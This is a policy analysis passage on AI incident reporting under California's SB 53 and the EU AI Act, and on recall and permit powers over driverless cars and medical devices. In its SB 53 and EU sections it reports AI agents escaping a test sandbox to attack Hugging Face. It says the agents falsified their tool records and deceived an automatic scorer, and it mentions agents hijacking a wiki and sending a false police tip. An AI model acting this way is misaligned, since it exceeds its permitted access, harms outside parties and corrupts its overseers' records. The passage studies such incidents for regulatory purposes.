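Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither said which part of the definition the breach failed to meet. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception, could apply. An incident must meet three conditions to qualify as that kind.

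The first is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task. Stronger evidence came in late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had falsified some of their tool records and organised projects to deceive the automatic scorer. Snow spoke more than two weeks before that report.

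The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deception.

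The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries far from the mass harm the law describes. One could reply that hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company and that some altered the records of their actions, which might be what an early loss of control looks like. The law does not define "materially", so either view is defensible, and the officials' conclusion looks less secure than it did in August.

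A developer also has to judge all this before it reports, though it may need weeks of investigation to learn whether the agents meant to deceive and how much the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to produce this information, so the law should not demand it beforehand. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that show a failure of safety or security. A developer can usually recognise these events within days.

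State politicians disagree about the remedy. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has itself asked for such an update (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

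### The same breach in the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The harm the breach caused and the models involved help explain why a similar incident could fall outside the Act.

Fischer and Presta, who cite that article, observe that the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. A developer that had not signed could more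 easily argue that it had nothing to report. The type of data also matters, because an incident in which intruders reach personal data may involve a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, while one in which they reach only test answers probably does not.

Whether the models were on the market matters because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. There are good arguments on both sides. OpenAI never meant to test anything in the real world, but the exception for real-world testing is meant to protect outsiders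 from experiments, and Hugging Face was an outsider.

An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. If Sol was already on the EU market, the AI Office has a firmer basis for requiring a report than it would after an attack by unreleased models alone, even though such models may be the most capable and have the fewest safeguards.

OpenAI has filed reports despite the uncertainty. Its agents took over a German wiki in May, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to satisfy. Nothing was stolen, and no measurable harm is known. A company may prefer to report too much when a regulator is watching, but the regulator cannot count on every developer to do so.

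According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### The false police tip

The tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted about a murder in Philadelphia is an easier case. The police system marked it as spam, so it led to none of the harms that the EU or the states list. The model had not deceived its developer either. The tip may count as a control incident under the federal practices if sending it broke one of Anthropic's limits, but Anthropic had not told the model to avoid submitting forms.

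Suppose instead that the police had acted on a similar tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest. SB 53 would require a report only if a loss of control had caused the injury, and the law does not define that term. In an EU country, a serious injury could meet the threshold directly, and a wrongful arrest might also infringe fundamental rights.

Anthropic detected the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If it had also reported to a regulator on 7 October, it would have met a 15-day deadline (13 October) but missed a 72-hour one (1 October).

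None of these AI laws requires the developer to tell the police department, which could have searched for other false tips. Fischer and Presta describe a similar problem in Australia. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Requiring developers to promptly notify anyone affected would address this problem more directly than shortening the deadline for telling the regulator.

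### An error by triage software

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses AI software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software ranks a woman with a serious infection too low, she waits four hours, and she suffers lasting organ damage. The EU AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and lasting organ damage is serious harm to health. The remaining question is whether the software led to the damage.

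The software could have caused the injury only indirectly, but indirect causes count. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes an example from the draft in which an AI system gives an incorrect medical analysis and a decision based on it leads to harm. The provider doesn't need proof that the software caused the damage, only a "reasonable likelihood". Suppose 10% of patients like this one suffer lasting damage when treated at once, and 25% when treated after four hours. Among 100 patients who wait, 25 suffer damage, and about 10 of them would have suffered it anyway. The probability that the delay caused this patient's damage is therefore 15/25, or 60%. If a nurse working without the software would have made the same mistake one time in five, the probability that the software caused the damage falls to 48% (0.6 × 0.8). The Act gives no figure for a reasonable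 likelihood, but 48% should be enough.

The provider may have less than 15 days to report, because the period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the hospital learns of the error on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March. The safe assumption is that the report is due by 16 March, which leaves the provider six days. If the patient had died, the ten-day limit would leave one day. The hospital must inform the provider immediately, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that, under the draft guidance, the hospital must report the incident itself if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

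The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the software in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Otherwise, a quick fix could destroy the version that made the error.

Article 73 would not require a report if a nurse noticed the mistake after ten minutes, which would make it a near miss, or if the woman waited four hours but recovered fully without serious harm. The provider should still record either event under its Article 72 monitoring plan, because ten such errors in a month would be good evidence that a serious one will follow.

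If the software is also a medical device, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health falls under the medical device rules, which already apply. If the software runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer may also have to report, but it may not hear about the patient unless the hospital or the software company tells it.

California's SB 53 would not require a report even if the patient had died. A wrong ranking involves no stolen weights, loss of control or deception, and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. If any regulator had jurisdiction over the case, it would be the medical device regulator.

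### Whether to require reports of near misses

Most of the breakouts in 2026 caused little measurable harm, and Fischer and Presta find that none has clearly met the state laws' definition. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. But most kinds of incident must be reported only if they result in death, injury or catastrophe, so much of the evidence arrives after the harm, when the public will often know about it anyway.

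The research organisation GovAI proposed a broader system in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. Each of its seven recommendations would close a gap that recent incidents revealed, but each also has a drawback.

| Recommendation | Gap it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Serious failures that happen to hurt nobody | The number of reports |
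| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Incidents before release, as at Hugging Face | Many tests provoke bad behaviour on purpose |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation | Access to trade secrets and a shortage of investigators |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were attacking it | An agent may remove or fake its identification |
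| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators may find that records are missing | Storage costs, privacy law and customers' contracts |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Honest reports create legal risk | Negligent companies might gain protection |
| Require plans for fixes, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | A report may change nothing | Regulators need expert staff |

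The most disputed question is whether near misses must be reported. Wei and Heim, who drew on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, count near misses as incidents because an event that could have caused harm may reveal the same fault as one that did. The objection is that officials could receive too many reports to read. Suppose ten developers each report 2,000 near misses a year, and an official needs an hour to read each report. Reading them all would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time staff, which a government could afford. But if developers forwarded every automatic alert and only 1% were real near misses, officials would have to read 2 million reports to find the same 20,000 near misses, which would require about 1,200 staff.

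The rule should therefore cover only near misses that a person has confirmed, and exclude behaviour that a test deliberately provoked and safely contained. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden further by letting developers combine less urgent events in periodic reports, or send a simple notice first and the details once they have dealt with the problem. They also argue that rules that cover more kinds of events should require less in each report. With these limits, the case for including near misses seems strong. An attack on another company would justify a notice within days, while a blocked attempt to leave a test environment could wait for a quarterly report.

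### Safe harbours

A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information would be equally valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Reporting therefore carries legal risk. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach after OpenAI had disclosed its part in it. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that rules which discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed.

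A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose an honest report would cost a company C in claims and penalties for the incident itself. If the company stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability p, and the company then pays C plus a fine F for failing to report. Reporting is cheaper only if C < p × (C + F), which means

F > C × (1 − p)/p

If C is €20 million and p is 20%, the fine has to exceed €80 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum would exceed €80 million for any company with a turnover above about €2.7 billion. The calculation leaves out reputation, the wish to prevent another incident and the chance that a regulator imposes less than the maximum.

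Governments can therefore raise the fine, make discovery more likely or make honest reporting less risky for companies. A safe harbour reduces that risk by limiting how others can use a report against the company that filed it. The EU offers only a mild version. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop anyone from using the facts in it.

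The main objection is that a safe harbour could protect a company from the people it harmed. If Hugging Face wanted compensation, OpenAI's own account might be its best evidence. A narrow safe harbour would avoid most of this problem. Courts could not use the report itself to establish liability, but plaintiffs could still demand the underlying logs and question employees. A company would lose the protection if it reported late or left out important facts. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly combines safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Nobody has shown how much more AI companies would report under such a rule, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. The pilot would have to compare reports with an independent source, such as outside audits of company logs, because a rise in reports could also mean there were more incidents.

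### Publication

Reporting an incident to a government does not make it public. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The text at CounselStack requires the summary to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only a few companies file a few reports, the summary may also have to omit most of what happened to keep those companies anonymous.

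There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report may describe an unrepaired software flaw or a method that other people could copy, and companies may write more frankly if competitors cannot read the result. But when reports are public, outsiders can find errors and raise questions that a small state office might miss. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, quickly identified the most important unanswered questions about the Hugging Face breach. They also criticise state laws that limit officials' ability to share what they learn about internal use, since the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security.

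Delaying publication can resolve part of this conflict. A regulator could share technical details immediately with the affected organisations and with agencies that can act on them, then publish an account of the incident and its cause once the developer has fixed the weakness. It would need to set a firm publication date, because a developer that benefits from secrecy has little reason to say the fix is complete. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

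## Suspending or recalling licensed products: driverless cars and medical devices

A regulator's options after an incident depend on its powers over the product. In California, a robotaxi company needs state permits, and the state can suspend them as soon as it loses confidence in the cars. Federal officials never approved those cars, so they rely mainly on recalls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before sale, but withdrawing a clearance can be harder than granting one.

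### Crash reports on driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. They apply to a list of manufacturers and operators, and cover both driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and brakes while a human stays attentive, if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

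| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company has notice | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car; for driverless systems, also a crash after which a vehicle needed towing |
| The 15th of the following month | For driverless systems only, other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

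A company has notice as soon as it learns of an alleged crash, even from a news story it has not checked. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the short deadline had little benefit, because the agency's own follow-up often began several days later, and that it forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,300.

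Companies also no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit theirs, so the count could fall after June 2025 even if the cars drove no better. They no longer confirm each month that they had nothing to report, so a month without reports may mean that nothing happened or that somebody forgot to file. NHTSA acknowledges that in older data, companies labelled some driver-assistance systems as driverless and some driverless systems as driver assistance.

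The order covers only crashes, meaning physical impacts. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are getting off but hits nothing, the company does not have to report it under the order. NHTSA can still investigate such an event, but must learn of it some other way.

### Recalls and permits

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has no approval to cancel. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix them for free. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, NHTSA can hear its arguments and order a recall, but may then have to prove its case in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use is enough to prove a defect, and that the government does not have to identify the engineering cause. Whether the number is significant depends partly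 on the failure rate and partly on how important the component is to safety.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can act faster, because nobody may run driverless cars on the state's roads without its permission. The table compares the two regimes, using the California rules that applied in the 2023 Cruise case.

| | Federal recall | California DMV permit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | Any of several listed grounds, including unsafe performance and misrepresentation |
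| Standard of proof | If contested, a significant number of failures | The department's own determination; no minimum number of events |
| Burden of proof | On NHTSA, if the company contests the recall | The DMV states its grounds, then the company must show that it has corrected the problem |
| Interim powers | Demands for information and provisional notices to owners, but no general power to take cars off the road | Immediate suspension; police may impound a car that keeps operating |
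| Appeal | A chance to respond before the order, then a federal court | The company has five days to request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days; the suspension continues meanwhile |
| Route back | A remedy that works; the cars often stay in use | The company demonstrates its corrections and applies for reinstatement |

The most important difference is who bears the burden of uncertainty. The cars usually keep driving while NHTSA investigates, but after a DMV suspension they stay off the road until the company has satisfied the department. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) notes that a suspension has no set length.

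### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

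California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the department's account of the next three weeks. Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol on 3 October and showed them video from the car. The footage officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

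Cruise said at the time that it had shown officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff also had not described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. As a result, the department left the meeting with a false picture of the crash.

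The DMV gave two grounds for suspending the permit. It said the cars were not safe for the public, because the attempt to pull over indicated that they "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which hindered the department in evaluating the cars. California DMV's companion *Order of Suspension*, which covers Cruise's separate permit to test without a driver, cites the same omission as creating an unreasonable risk to the public.

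The department cited no crash rate and would have learned very little from one. Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles without a human driver, and one dragging in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 200 million miles and one in 900,000. The car's behaviour was informative because Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a collision, so any of them might have done the same with a person underneath.

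The order suspending Cruise's self-driving cars in California relies on only one crash. *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) presented the suspension as following a series of high-profile accidents, which may well have made officials less patient.

The effect of the omission is hard to separate from that of the dragging. The DMV could have ordered a suspension on the unsafe-performance ground alone, and it waited 11 days after seeing the full video. A later case suggests that candour helps, although the crash was also much less severe. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had only minor injuries, and the car did not drag anyone. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on the fifth day. NHTSA opened an investigation,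 and Waymo kept operating.

The suspension was also narrower than a ban, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reports that the state's utilities commission, which licenses passenger transport, suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise soon afterwards. Cruise needed both permits to run its driverless taxi service.

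Cruise never used the process for reinstating its suspended permits. Within days of the suspension it stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. A year later it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine because its crash report to NHTSA had also left out that the car dragged the pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

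### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report, with no crashes or injuries. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that similar events had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. This was a sensible inference from the fleet's mileage, since a single video from a large fleet is good evidence that other cases have gone unseen, although it is weak evidence of how often they happen.

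Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and some cars waiting for a bus moved on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo's engineers also identified the fault in October, while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. Waymo did not need federal approval before deploying the release.

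| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known event caused by the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the software in all affected cars |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will stop operating in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
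| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a loading school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo owned all the cars and had updated every one before it filed the recall, so it had no other owners to notify and nothing left to repair. The filing still mattered because it recorded what Waymo considered the defect to be and the date by which it said it had fixed it. NHTSA could then check later events against both.

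Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined because it believed its software changes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A few months later, Waymo did restrict its service after finding that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. It had no permanent fix, so it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded these measures as an interim remedy that had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026. Limiting service during school runs would have been a similar precaution while Waymo checked whether its software fix worked.

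### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The fix did not end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 violations, including five after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five are weak evidence against it. But Education Week (2026) reported in January that bus cameras in Austin had continued to record violations after the recall.

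The best-documented of these incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes how the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

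Changing the software so that cars no longer avoid obstructing a bus would not have prevented this. Waymo could therefore have fixed the defect described in its recall report while its cars kept passing buses for another reason. A recall that defined the problem as passing a stopped bus, whatever the cause, would have better matched the danger to children. Education Week reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that took place before the faulty software existed must have had another cause.

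In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, to assess the fix and find the causes of the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had completed the fix. This doesn't establish whether incidents became more or less frequent, because the period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it. Suppose NHTSA's count covered nine school weeks before the fix and 36 after it. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If 55% did, the weekly rate fell by about 70%, and if 90% did, it more than doubled. A full comparison would also have to allow for changes in the size of the fleet.

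NHTSA must know which it was, but outsiders cannot work it out. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency marked the total as confidential. The public figures also cover different things. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, Austin documented 19 violations, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin.

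Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March. If so, its cars have probably improved a great deal. The 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. By the rule of three, about 20 school weeks without a citation would mean a rate of at most 0.15 a week, a fall of about 90%. This estimate is less reliable than the calculation implies, because the clean period starts just after the last citation, so Waymo did not choose it independently of the result, and because a citation depends on a camera recording the car and an official deciding to act. The improvement would also date from March, so it is unclear whether the November fix did much by itself.

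The recall query was less than a month old at the beginning of December 2026. It could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that the query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's own vehicles. Those vehicles remain in service.

### How the FDA handles a faulty device

Medical device law requires reports at a lower threshold than either the crash order or the state laws on advanced AI. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer has only five working days to report if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.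 Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

These reports often lack basic details such as the date, so they are more useful for prompting an investigation than for measuring how often problems occur. The company usually takes the next step. The FDA calls it a correction if the company repairs or changes devices in use, and a removal if it takes them away. The company must report either one within ten working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes, according to how likely and how serious the harm would be. The examples below involve hypothetical software that looks for strokes in brain scans.

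| Class | Danger | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The software silently skips scans from one type of scanner, and doctors rely on its alerts |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Alerts arrive a few minutes late, but doctors read every scan anyway |
| III | Harm is unlikely | The screen displays the wrong version number |

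As with cars, a recall may be just a software update, and the hospital may never stop using the device, so a class I recall is not a ban. The FDA assigns that class based on what could happen if nobody fixed the device, even if no one has been hurt.

Companies start nearly all medical device recalls themselves, partly because the FDA can order one if they refuse. The FDA can also withdraw premarket approval, which the riskiest devices need.

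| | Ordered recall | Withdrawal of premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The device would probably cause serious harm or death | The device is unsafe or ineffective, the application contained a false statement, or the company repeatedly failed to file reports, among other grounds |
| Standard of proof | A "reasonable probability" of that harm | For safety, the evidence no longer gives reasonable assurance; a false statement of material fact is a ground by itself |
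| Burden of proof | On the FDA | On the FDA, but a gap in the company's evidence may be enough |
| Interim powers | An order to stop distribution and tell users to stop using the device | Temporary suspension of the approval, after the offer of a hearing, if serious harm or death is reasonably probable |
| Appeal | A hearing within ten days of the order | A hearing before withdrawal, then review by experts or a court |
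| Route back | A correction that the FDA accepts | A new approval |

Most AI devices reached the market through clearance rather than premarket approval. To get clearance, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The law sets out no procedure for withdrawing a clearance comparable to the one for withdrawing an approval. In 2011 the FDA withdrew its clearance of Menaflex, a knee implant, after concluding that it should not have granted it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency could not rely on a general power to correct its own mistakes and should have used the slower statutory procedure for reclassifying a device. The practical threat for most AI devices is therefore an ordered recall or a lawsuit rather than the loss of permission to sell.

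### Recalls of AI devices

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test of how well they worked on patients or patient data.

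The early timing of recalls is a good reason to monitor a new device closely in its first year, but it may be partly an artefact of how recent many AI devices are. A device authorised in 2023, for example, had not had time to be recalled in its fifth year. A fairer measure would divide the recalls in each year after authorisation by the number of devices observed for that long.

The link between recalls and missing validation also needs a comparison with all AI devices. If 75% of recalled devices lacked validation but so did 75% of all AI devices, recall rates would be the same with or without validation. Company size is a further complication, because Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies' products may be more widely used, or the companies may be better at finding faults and more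 careful to report them. Clinical testing measures diagnostic errors, so it would plausibly have caught some before release, but the study cannot show how many.

In later data from Ren and colleagues, a similar share of devices had been recalled, at 4.8% of the sample. The researchers found no injury reports or safety notices for about half of the recalled devices, so many recalls probably began with a company's own checks or a customer's complaint.

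### Changes agreed in advance

A device that improves with new data causes a problem for a regulator that approved one version. If every update needs a new review, companies will put off improvements, but if no update is reviewed, the approval will soon describe software that is no longer in use. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan.

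Suppose the plan for the stroke software allows retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes. The company tests it on 200 scans that show a stroke, and it finds 184, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 95%, so the true figure could be below 90%. The plan should therefore specify whether the 90% minimum applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval. Under the second rule, the software would have to find about 189 of the 200 strokes, instead of 180.

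Such a plan gives the regulator a clear condition to enforce. A company that released a version that scored 85% would have broken the terms of its authorisation, even if no patient was harmed. But the plan covers only the effects that somebody thought to test. Waymo's engineers introduced the school-bus fault while trying to improve their cars' predictions, and that release might have passed a test of prediction accuracy alone.

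### Whether restriction depends on a measured rate of harm

Regulators often act because they have lost confidence in a company or because it has broken a condition, rather than because its product's rate of harm has crossed some limit. Cruise is the clearest example. California stopped its driverless car service after one crash, without citing a rate, and half of the state's stated reasons concerned what Cruise had failed to disclose. Similarly, under medical device law, a company can lose its approval for a false statement in its application even if the device has hurt nobody.

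This is a reasonable way to regulate, because serious harms are usually so rare that a rate means little until many people have been exposed, and any rate depends on records that the company supplies. If officials suspect that a company discloses only half of its serious events, they have to double its reported rates, and if they have no idea what share it discloses, they cannot use those rates at all.

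Waymo's case fits the claim less well. Its cars repeatedly broke a traffic law, but neither the violations nor the school district's requests led to a suspension. Waymo also used rates. It found the fault by noticing that certain events had become more frequent, and its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall. These rates measured a dangerous act rather than harm, since no collision had occurred. Waymo's low overall crash rate may have made officials more patient, but no official has given that as a reason.

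The claim that recalls depend on trust is weakest when a company contests one. To win a contested vehicle recall, NHTSA must show a significant number of failures, and the failure rate helps determine what counts as significant. The FDA classifies recalls by how likely and how serious it expects the harm to be, which does not depend on trust either.

In most of these cases, officials or companies acted on evidence that a particular failure could happen again, such as a car pulling over with a person underneath or software misreading a scan. How much officials trusted the company affected how long they would wait for proof. An operator that wants to keep its permit after a serious incident should therefore give the regulator the whole sequence of events at once, including what the system did after impact.

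## Restricting general-purpose models that needed no approval

California suspended Cruise's permits when it lost confidence in the company, but ChatGPT and Claude have no permits to suspend. The EU has partly filled this gap by giving the European Commission powers to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used these powers against any model. Restrictions have come mainly from developers themselves or from governments using other laws.

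### The Commission's powers over a model

If a developer's AI agent broke into an outside company and the European Commission wanted to know whether the model behind it should stay on the market, the Commission would usually begin by asking the developer for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request the documents that the developer must already keep, and anything else needed to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission must say why it is asking, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

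The AI Office can next test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, without first requesting information. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

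The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators' access to include the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who could not run the model behind most of the attacking agents. However, the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could count against some of the few people who have done such work.

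The third step is to request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

1. The developer complies with its duties on documentation, copyright and having an EU representative (Articles 53 and 54).
2. The developer reduces a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.
3. The developer restricts the model's availability, withdraws it or recalls it.

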